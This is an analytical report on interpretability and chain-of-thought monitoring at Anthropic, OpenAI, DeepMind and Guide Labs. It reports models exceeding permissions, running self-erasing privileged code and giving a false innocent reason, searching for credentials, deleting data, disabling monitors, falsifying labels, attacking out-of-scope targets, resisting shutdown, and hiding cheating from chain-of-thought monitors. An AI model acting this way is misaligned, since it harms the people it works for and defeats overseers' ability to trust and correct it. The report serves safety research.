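Anthropic learned of the most serious incidents with Mythos Preview by means other than interpretability. Before letting staff use an early version widely, the company held a 24-hour review that included interpretability researchers. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and admits it had not known how risky these early versions were.

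In one case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to run code with extra privileges and designed the code to erase itself afterwards. Researchers examining the transcript found that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active at that point. This was useful evidence because the model had given an innocent reason for the clean-up, but the researchers were explaining an incident they already knew about.

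The researchers also did not always know how to prevent an action they understood. In one transcript, the model was searching for passwords, and it went back to ordinary methods when they turned down a feature for unsafe code. Turning the feature up also reduced the searching, because the model began refusing the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase caused more misbehaviour and only a large one caused refusals. An engineer who adjusted the feature without testing each case could therefore make the model's behaviour worse.

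The researchers also tried to work out how training had produced the bad behaviour, but had trouble tracing it to particular features. A simple text search of the training data for telltale phrases and commands sometimes worked better.

Anthropic used the same monitoring on Claude Opus 4.7. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to complete a user's task, and that interpretability indicates it is aware of breaking rules when it does. The company had made almost the same finding about the earlier model in April and had not eliminated the problem by June.

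### A dated commitment, and its retirement

In February 2026, Anthropic made part of its interpretability ambition a formal goal with a deadline in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that the roadmap replaced the company's binding pledge to pause.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the goal's original wording. The company promised systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour that "will incorporate findings from our interpretability research", with a target date of 1 October 2026. It aimed to use interpretability to learn things that behavioural methods could not show. It also planned to test its conclusions thoroughly, probably by running the assessment on deliberately misaligned models.

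This target was much easier than the one in Amodei's essay, since a company can include interpretability in an assessment without detecting most problems. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part, compared with high confidence in the rest. One reason was that there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new frontier model before its release.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form". It said interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than intended. It had also checked a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that other reviews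 had missed, so the company no longer runs it routinely.

This was a fairly candid account, and the system cards support the claim about interpretability. But Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had shown it more than behavioural methods could, which was the aim. The awareness findings in the Mythos Preview card suggest that it had, at least for that model. A red-teaming goal that the company retired on the same day was much easier to judge because it included a clear test, which the interpretability goal did not. Anthropic had promised to build a system that found jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants in its bug bounty, and it reported that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons.

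Anthropic says it is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Its current roadmap has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment, apart from a promise to keep the public constitution up to date. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Anthropic still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it thinks is plausible as soon as early 2027. No outsider can enforce either statement. The company wrote the goal, judged its own progress and withdrew the goal, with no sanction beyond publicity.

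### How close the 2027 goal is

By December 2026 Anthropic had made interpretability a regular part of its safety assessments, which few companies had done. But Anthropic had not shown that interpretability reliably detects most model problems.

In February, Anthropic wrote that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgment from them, so it had to combine many kinds of evidence. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks examining Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that such an investigation would have caught a misaligned goal that was active in a wide range of situations. It did not consider it likely that the investigation would catch one that appeared only in situations the researchers had not studied. The earlier example of a model that wrote insecure code only if the year was 2024 would fall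 into this second category.

Six months later, Anthropic was still careful about what its tools could do. Its August risk report, as quoted by thezvi, defines misalignment as what a reasonable person would object to if they had full understanding, "e.g. via powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". By this definition, a model could be misaligned in ways that nobody can yet detect.

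Better tools would also help only if someone used them at the right time. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that the company noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records. Reading ordinary logs was enough to find the problem.

The 2027 goal would be easier to judge if Anthropic published a detection rate. It could plant 20 different flaws in copies of a current model, then have one team look for them using only the model's behaviour and another using only its internals. Suppose the behavioural team finds 14 and the internals team finds 12, including 3 that the behavioural team missed. Interpretability would have detected 60% of the flaws, which counts as "most", but raised the total found only from 14 to 17. The extra 3 matter more for safety than the 60%. The test would still not cover accidental flaws.

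None of this contradicts Amodei's longer forecast, which extends to at least 2030. But the gap that worried him has not closed, because Anthropic's models have become far more capable while its researchers still cannot fully characterise the models' goals.

### Different choices at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The three labs do not appear to publish comparable figures for spending on interpretability, so their research directions are easier to compare than their resources.

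Google DeepMind had begun to move away from sparse autoencoders a month before Amodei's essay appeared. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks unlike those in the detector's training data. For comparison, they used a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. The probe was nearly perfect. Detectors built from the autoencoder's features did worse, even though an autoencoder takes far more work to train. The team then lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

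The result is a serious problem for using sparse autoencoders to flag model problems. But an autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. This advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. Anthropic's researchers started monitoring Mythos Preview with a list of concepts they had chosen, though they added other features they noticed along the way.

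In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, and his colleagues gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network. They now prefer to start from a specific safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. For example, earlier that year Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini had seemed to resist being shut down in a test. They read the model's chain of thought, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and rewrote the prompt to clarify this. The resistance disappeared, and they had not needed to examine any activations.

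OpenAI has continued to work with sparse autoencoders, and in 2024 its researchers used one to extract 16 million features from GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out much of what the network was doing.

A later OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), was more encouraging. Miles Wang and colleagues examined models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They found a "toxic persona" feature that predicted whether a model would behave this way, and that a little further training on good examples largely restored normal behaviour. However, OpenAI has relied more on reading its models' chains of thought for everyday monitoring.

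There is little sign that Amodei's commercial challenge changed what DeepMind or OpenAI did. DeepMind changed direction because of its own experiments, and OpenAI had started its work on features before he issued it.

### Whether mechanistic interpretability can deliver safety

Nanda is also one of the best-informed critics of the hope behind the 2027 goal. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that researchers have no realistic path to detecting deception with high reliability in very capable systems. Interpretability tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and a search that finds no deception does not prove there is none. He thought behavioural methods had serious limits too, so he recommended combining several imperfect checks.

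Amodei's position is closer to this than the MRI comparison suggests. He wrote that interpretability is not all-or-nothing and that each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to rely on a clean scan. Nanda's objection would apply in full if a lab released a model only because its scan had found no deception, but in its February report Anthropic also relied on the model's limited abilities, its training history and the monitoring of its work.

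Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect to compress its workings into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They point to more than a decade of methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. Their case is supported by a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers traced how the model picked the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test, but their explanation only partly held when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

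Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach, in which researchers look for large-scale patterns that correspond to properties such as honesty, then monitor or adjust those patterns without explaining every component. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he has a stake in the argument.

Defenders of mechanistic work can reply that a partial explanation may be enough for a particular purpose. An engineer does not need to understand all of Mythos Preview to notice that a concealment feature is active while the model edits a file. Defenders can also argue that a decade is a short time for a new science, and that researchers only recently began tracing circuits in large language models.

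The Mythos Preview assessment gives each side some support. The sparse autoencoder it used came out of the mechanistic programme, and the autoencoder's features revealed training problems that Anthropic then fixed. But to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, Anthropic used patterns found by comparing pairs of prompts, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The 29% figure came from the verbaliser, which Anthropic classes as "a non-mechanistic interpretability technique". The verbaliser does not trace any computation, and it can invent details. Anthropic regards its output as solid evidence only when it consistently mentions the same concept, especially at several points in a transcript.

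## Keeping models' written reasoning readable

The verbaliser that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview puts a model's activations into words. Most frontier models now also write a chain of thought before they answer, which is easier to use because reading it requires no special tools. The closest the industry has come to a shared norm on interpretability was in 2025, when researchers from rival labs publicly agreed that this text was worth protecting, although no law required them to.

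### Why the text can reveal an intention

Labs train reasoning models by giving them problems and rewarding good results. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its written reasoning, or chain of thought, sound respectable. The chain of thought may then contain things that training would discourage in an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases that models have written when misbehaving, such as "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A second AI system can read this text and block the action or alert a person.

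Models sometimes have to write their reasoning down. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word of output. To carry a result from the last layer back to the first, the model has to write it down and read it again. For example, a hypothetical network that could do 3 successive steps of reasoning per word would have to write at least three intermediate results before answering a problem that needed 12. A model would probably need a great deal of planning to steal its own parameters unnoticed, so some of the plan should appear in the text.

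Models also tend to reason in writing when they don't need to. This is less reliable, since further training could remove the habit.

Even a long chain of thought may leave out what matters. The model can do some of its reasoning only in its activations, including the parts that would reveal misconduct. It can also reach an answer for one reason and give another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes health questions that researchers altered in a way that shifted the model's answers. The chain of thought gave a rationale that seemed independent of the alteration, so a reader could not easily tell that the alteration had affected the answers.

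### Why graders should not see it

A developer who finds bad behaviour described in a model's written reasoning might want to penalise those descriptions. Suppose the model cheats on 10 of every 100 coding tasks and its reasoning mentions the cheating each time. If the developer penalises any mention of cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. If cheating still improves the answer's score, leaving it out gives the higher total score. After training, the model might still cheat on 10 tasks but mention it on only 1, so the developer's monitor would show a 90% improvement.

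The norm therefore allows a lab to read its models' chains of thought, but the lab should not show them to the graders used in training. Even this does not remove all the pressure that training puts on the text. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters usually write both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good may also make its reasoning look good. If a lab uses the text to find and fix flaws in its training exercises, it may also gradually select for models that exploit flaws without mentioning them.

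### What the researchers agreed

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" (2025) argued that chains of thought offer a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI, and that labs should use it alongside other safety methods. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute helped write the paper. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, endorsed it.

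The paper recommends that labs develop standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, a lab whose model became harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. But the paper accepts that a lab might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour.

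These recommendations come from individuals, and the paper states that they do not necessarily represent their employers' views. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, as Gizmodo pointed out when OpenAI released a model that was much harder to monitor.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a behaviour of interest by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI's main score, g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor flags by the share of good runs that it clears. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 runs in which the model cheated and clears 90 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

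A monitor that flags everything scores 0 (1 × 0), and so does one that flags nothing (0 × 1). Counting correct verdicts would be misleading because a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time if only 1 run in 100 is bad.

To calculate the score, researchers need tests for which they already know the right verdict. They may plant a hint in a question and see whether the monitor can detect that the hint changed the answer. They may set a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems and see whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. Or they may check the model's code for cheating and see whether the monitor reaches the same verdict from the chain of thought.

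Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for the score, so other labs can use them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer resources, in which an ordinary language model rates the text for legibility and coverage, meaning roughly whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer. Every lab could easily adopt this method, but clear and apparently complete text can still omit a motive.

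### Less readable, and apparently better behaved

Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Astra's system card reports a substantial decline. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI shows these scores only in charts, but it published numbers for several related measures.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
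|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought that followed instructions about their own style or content (medium-length texts) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Flags for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | — | 73 | 34 |
| Simulated coding tasks with milder flags | — | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Simulated coding tasks in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test | — | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first row shows controllability. Researchers ask a model to write its reasoning in a certain way, for instance only in lowercase letters, and check whether it does. A low figure is better, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could evade monitoring in some adversarial tests.

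Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, though not on every test. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI reports that tests by the AI Security Institute suggest the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the main reason to expect incriminating text, which is that the model needs to write out its reasoning to complete the task.

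OpenAI released Astra because it judged the model better behaved. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, but more flags for searching for credentials.

The fall in severe flags may partly reflect the fall in monitorability, because OpenAI counted the flags with its own monitor, and monitors given both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. As a rough check, if the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions, its 73 flags represent about 91 actions. If Astra took just as many, the monitor caught only 34 of 91, or 37%. A drop that large seems unlikely for severe actions, because OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are often obvious without any reasoning text, and monitors given only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some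 of the fall in flags therefore probably reflects better behavior.

In a simulated research task, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for testing, and at a high reasoning setting Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

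The AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack software outside its assignment, using a simulation with no real network access. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute's researchers could still tell from the chain of thought that Astra had not simply overlooked the limits, because it often considered which targets were in scope and then attacked others anyway. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the researchers could not tell how much this affected its actions.

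OpenAI has not found the cause of the increase in controllability. It is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the increase. If OpenAI is right, a lab can follow the norm against directly grading the chain of thought and still end up with a model that is harder to monitor.

### Who has broken the norm

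Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that graders saw chains of thought by accident.

| Lab | Models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Exposed chains of thought, apparently because the lab had not decided whether to avoid this |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Another error exposed about 8% of training episodes |
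| OpenAI | Several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs |

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the three Anthropic cases. It notes that Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its safety argument for Mythos Preview, so protecting them was not a top priority. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges errors in training and several other processes, and concedes that this level of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

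The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading, scanned its past training and found that it had made the mistake too. A lab that has announced no breach may therefore not have looked for one. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 paper, but that does not show how those companies train their models.

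OpenAI concluded that accidentally grading its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning probably did little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern. The grader's scores barely depended on whether it saw the reasoning, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant.

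The reviewer still worries about rare evidence. If 1.5% of runs were affected, and the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, the grader would see the wish in only 15 runs per million. If it marked the model down each time, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. Its monitorability score would not change, because the rest of its reasoning would be as readable as before. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%. OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot calculate how much influence such a small share of runs might have had.

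This norm is easy to check, unlike most promises about interpretability. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes exposed the chain of thought, the chance that none of the 100 would show it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At 1.5%, the same check would find the problem 78% of the time. It would almost certainly miss an error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. To catch errors that rare, a lab can automatically change the reasoning, keep the rest of the run the same, and see whether the reward changes.

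Redwood's rough guess is that a reliable process would have taken Anthropic a couple of person-weeks to build. An outside auditor with access to the training records could run the same checks without having to judge whether the lab understands its model.

### The commercial case for less text

Shorter reasoning saves a lab money and makes its product more attractive, because customers get answers sooner. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises that the model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, compared with 75 for Sol. The announcement does not attribute the gain to shorter reasoning alone. Astra's short chains of thought are also the main reason it is harder to monitor. Monitoring costs money too. OpenAI now monitors Astra whenever it is used with tools, and says this takes significant computing power.

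Labs also have a reason to show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, because rivals can train their own models on the full text. The lab's own monitors can still read the original, but outsiders are less likely to notice if it becomes less readable. Even Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with an older model's.

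The greatest threat may come from designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything down. In a looped transformer, the activations pass through the same layers several times before the model produces its next word. The network in the earlier example, which does 3 steps per word, could do all 12 steps in four passes before writing a word.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers. Several safety experts were less alarmed by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that rivals would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, raised this concern with Pachocki and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. An agreement among labs could remove the advantage of being first to abandon readable text, but a joint refusal to use a faster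 design might violate antitrust law.

### What could hold the norm in place

OpenAI, at least, has already followed the 2025 paper's advice to test monitorability and publish the result, reporting a bad one in its system card. It apparently also followed the advice to consider the result before release, and decided that the model's better behaviour outweighed it. The paper allows such a decision, so OpenAI could follow all three recommendations while its model became less readable.

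OpenAI has since made a firmer promise, stating in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It has not said what the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell when the company has reached it. It is also studying substitutes, including monitors that read activations and training that encourages models to confess.

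A lab could make such a promise more precise with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes a safety case that relies on readable reasoning. The lab would have to show that the written reasoning was still monitorable, and that the model could not cause a catastrophe through reasoning it did not write down. Astra makes the second claim harder to support, because it can do so much without a chain of thought. According to the roadmap, researchers need significant advances before they can build a robust case of this kind.

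Customers could also ask for readable reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article in the trade publication eWeek, raises the question of what happens when AI becomes more capable while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. A bank could refuse to let an agent handle payments unless the supplier reported a monitorability score for the exact settings the bank would use. But the bank also wants fast, cheap agents, and much of the benefit of monitoring would go to people who aren't its customers.

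### The argument against a law

A legislature could ban labs from showing chains of thought to graders, and inspectors could enforce the ban, but it might outlaw a useful safety method. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that some ways of supervising a model's reasoning could substantially improve its behaviour. They warn that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could prevent labs from using them. OpenAI's experience with Astra also suggests that a ban would not be enough to keep chains of thought informative.

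Requiring a minimum monitorability score would leave labs free to choose their methods, but they could game it. Scores generally rise with the length of the reasoning, so a lab could test its model at a setting that produces long reasoning and sell it at a setting that produces short reasoning. It could also train the model to do well on the official tests, which would make the score less informative, just as grading a model's written reasoning makes that reasoning less informative.

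A ban on reasoning without text would be even harder to write. Every transformer does some reasoning in its activations, so lawmakers would have to decide how much to allow, and they might rule out a safer design that nobody has invented yet.

Legal scrutiny could make chains of thought a less accurate record of models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that labs show chains of thought to users, because embarrassing or legally risky passages would pressure labs to train models to write safer-looking text. Labs could face the same pressure if courts and regulators routinely used chains of thought as evidence against them.

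A duty to report avoids most of these problems. The EU's Code of Practice already lists a loss of readability as an example of a change that labs should report to the AI Office. A stricter version could require every lab to publish readability scores measured at the settings it sells, and to disclose how often graders saw the reasoning and how the lab checked this. Labs would remain free to change their methods, but outsiders could compare labs and notice a decline across the industry.

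Such a rule would have to come soon to be of much use. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job labs now give it. This is one commentator's forecast, but major legislation usually takes longer than a year.

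## Language models designed to be interpretable

If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, labs will need another way to understand their models' behavior. They can inspect networks after training, as Anthropic does, or design models to be interpretable from the start. Rudin argued for designing interpretable models in credit and criminal justice, where simple models work well. Two recent projects have tried this with language models, which are far more complex.

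### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron has thousands of connections, so even a simple behaviour may involve a large part of the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small OpenAI models in which each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

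The researchers trained these models on Python code. After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, and it kept fewer as training went on. The resulting model has too few connections to spread one concept over many neurons.

To test whether the models were readable, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

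The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. A later layer uses the first neuron to find where the quotation began, then copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where it determines which mark the model writes.

In another case, the researchers used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model has to close a nested list with two brackets and a flat list with one, and it detects nesting by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but 0.02 in 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to leave out a bracket at the end of a long nested list, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

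This is unusually strong evidence that the researchers understood a mechanism. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

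### Predictions that pass through named concepts

The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that extends the concept bottleneck to open-ended text. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs first built a list of concepts. The company had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice. It trained a classifier on the results and used the classifier to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

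When Steerling predicts a word, a concept module splits the list of numbers that the transformer computed into three parts: the named concepts, about 100,000 further concepts that the model learned without names, and a residual containing whatever is left. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so anyone running the model can calculate how much each part contributed to a word's score.

Suppose the model gives the word "court" a score of 6. The concept "tennis" contributes 3.6, "law" contributes 0.5, the unnamed concepts contribute 1.2, and the residual contributes 0.7. The concept module then accounts for 5.3 of the 6 points, or 88%. Guide Labs reports an average of 87.6% for Steerling.

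The 88% figure includes the unnamed concepts. It would be the same if the named concepts had contributed 1.2 points and the unnamed ones 4.1, but a reader would understand much less of the prediction. The three parts would add up exactly even if the concepts were badly chosen, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out.

Guide Labs tested whether its names for concepts made sense. People rated how well several names fitted the words most typical of a concept, without knowing who or what had written each name. The company's machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is encouraging, but the ratings covered only 34 concepts and tested the list of concepts rather than the trained model. In a test of the model, an AI judge compared each concept's name with the words that the concept made most likely, and gave an average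 rating of 3.77 out of 5.

Users can also turn a concept up or down to change what the model writes. Guide Labs scored the results out of 2, combining how strongly the concept appeared with how well the text read. Steerling scored 1.148 after extra training for this purpose. An earlier version had scored 1.156 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead. Turning up the concept made it appear more strongly than prompting did, but the writing was worse.

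*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study of Steerling and an ordinary model of similar size, concludes that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors. But it describes Steerling's named concepts as medical, when only about 8% of them fall under medicine, so it may not have tested Steerling fairly.

### The cost of a readable model

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of equal ability, whereas Steerling's concept module adds only about 4% to the number of parameters.

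Suppose an ordinary model takes 160,000 GPU-hours to train, which is roughly what Steerling's main training run took on 320 chips. If the concept module's computing cost is in proportion to its size, the comparison looks like this:

| Design | GPU-hours | Time on 320 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 160,000 | 21 days |
| Ordinary model plus a concept module | 166,000 | 22 days |
| Weight-sparse model, 100 times the cost | 16 million | 6 years |
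| Weight-sparse model, 1,000 times the cost | 160 million | 57 years |

OpenAI measured its penalty on much smaller models, so the last two rows are only illustrative. The penalty would also apply to every answer, so one that cost 1 cent to produce with an ordinary model would cost between $1 and $10 with the sparse model.

Much of this penalty comes from the hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for block multiplication are about 16 times faster than the rest. Gao and colleagues think that better software could narrow the gap but that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

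The 4% for Steerling does not include labelling the training text or any loss of ability. To measure that loss, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module. It reports a small penalty that stays fixed as models grow. But when the company removed the residual, so that the whole prediction had to pass through the concepts, the model lost so much ability that Guide Labs put the residual back. The penalty is therefore small partly because some of each prediction can bypass the concepts.

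Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The company made this comparison itself, and those models also differ from Steerling in their training data and methods. Steerling is also far from the frontier, solving 8.5% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, a test that leading models had largely mastered by 2024.

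Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/130 of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk. OpenAI's sparse models are even smaller, and its researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

### Why no frontier lab sells one

No frontier lab appears to sell a model of either kind. The cost of weight-sparse models is enough to explain their absence. A concept module is much cheaper, but a lab that adopted one would risk an enormous training run on a design that nobody has tested at that scale.

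Steerling's training shows why that might worry a lab. Late in the main run, the named and unnamed concepts began to carry overlapping information, which made it harder to tell what each contributed. Guide Labs had not seen this in its smaller trials. It reduced the problem with further training, but a frontier lab would have far more money at stake if something similar happened.

A lab would also struggle to prove that its model was more interpretable than a rival's. OpenAI's researchers count the connections in a circuit, while Guide Labs uses four measures of how well its concepts work, so nobody can compare the two results directly. Even Guide Labs' own measures depend on different design choices. Training on more text improved the match between concepts and words, while making the model larger did more to separate named concepts from unnamed ones.

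Interpretability researchers have little reason to settle on a common standard. As Orgad and colleagues point out, a new machine-learning method normally has to beat established benchmarks, but interpretability researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful for anything.

It is also unclear who would pay more for a readable model. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that auditors, insurers and large buyers could create a market by demanding evidence about a model's internals. The paper gives no sales figures and acknowledges that the necessary tools and trained staff do not yet exist at scale. So far, labs' customers, investors and insurers have shown little sign of demanding such evidence.

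### Who might pay for interpretability

The most obvious customers are businesses that have to justify their decisions. A bank using a model like Steerling could list the concepts behind an output and their exact contributions, much like the deductions on a credit scorecard. But a concept can contain information its name doesn't suggest, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. A bank's report could give the correct contribution for "sports" and still hide discrimination. For many lending decisions, the bank could avoid this problem by using a scorecard instead.

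A developer might pay for interpretability to save money on training. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics study in which researchers traced which training examples helped and which did harm, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Similar savings on a frontier model would be worth a great deal, though a method for training robots may not work as well there.

Scientists might pay to learn what a model has discovered. Orgad and colleagues cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from a model and taught them to human players. A drug company would have a strong reason to do the same with a model that predicted disease better than its scientists could.

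The robotics and chess examples do not require a new kind of language model, because researchers can study existing ones. Investors including Anthropic have also backed this approach, putting $50 million in April 2025 into Goodfire, which mainly develops tools for analysing trained networks. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a research organisation, to analyse Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and reported finding patterns that matched known parts of genes. The match suggests that the tools work, but it is not yet a discovery.

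OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire suggests that a frontier lab saw value in its staff and tools, but it is weaker evidence of demand from ordinary customers. Goodfire's product is also easier to sell than Guide Labs' because customers can use Goodfire's tools on models they already have, whereas Guide Labs has to persuade them to switch to a less capable model.

### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

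The main objection to both designs is that people may understand every part of a model and still not know what it will do. In Steerling, about 96% of the parameters are in the transformer, which does most of its computation before the concept module receives any input. Madsen and colleagues state that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

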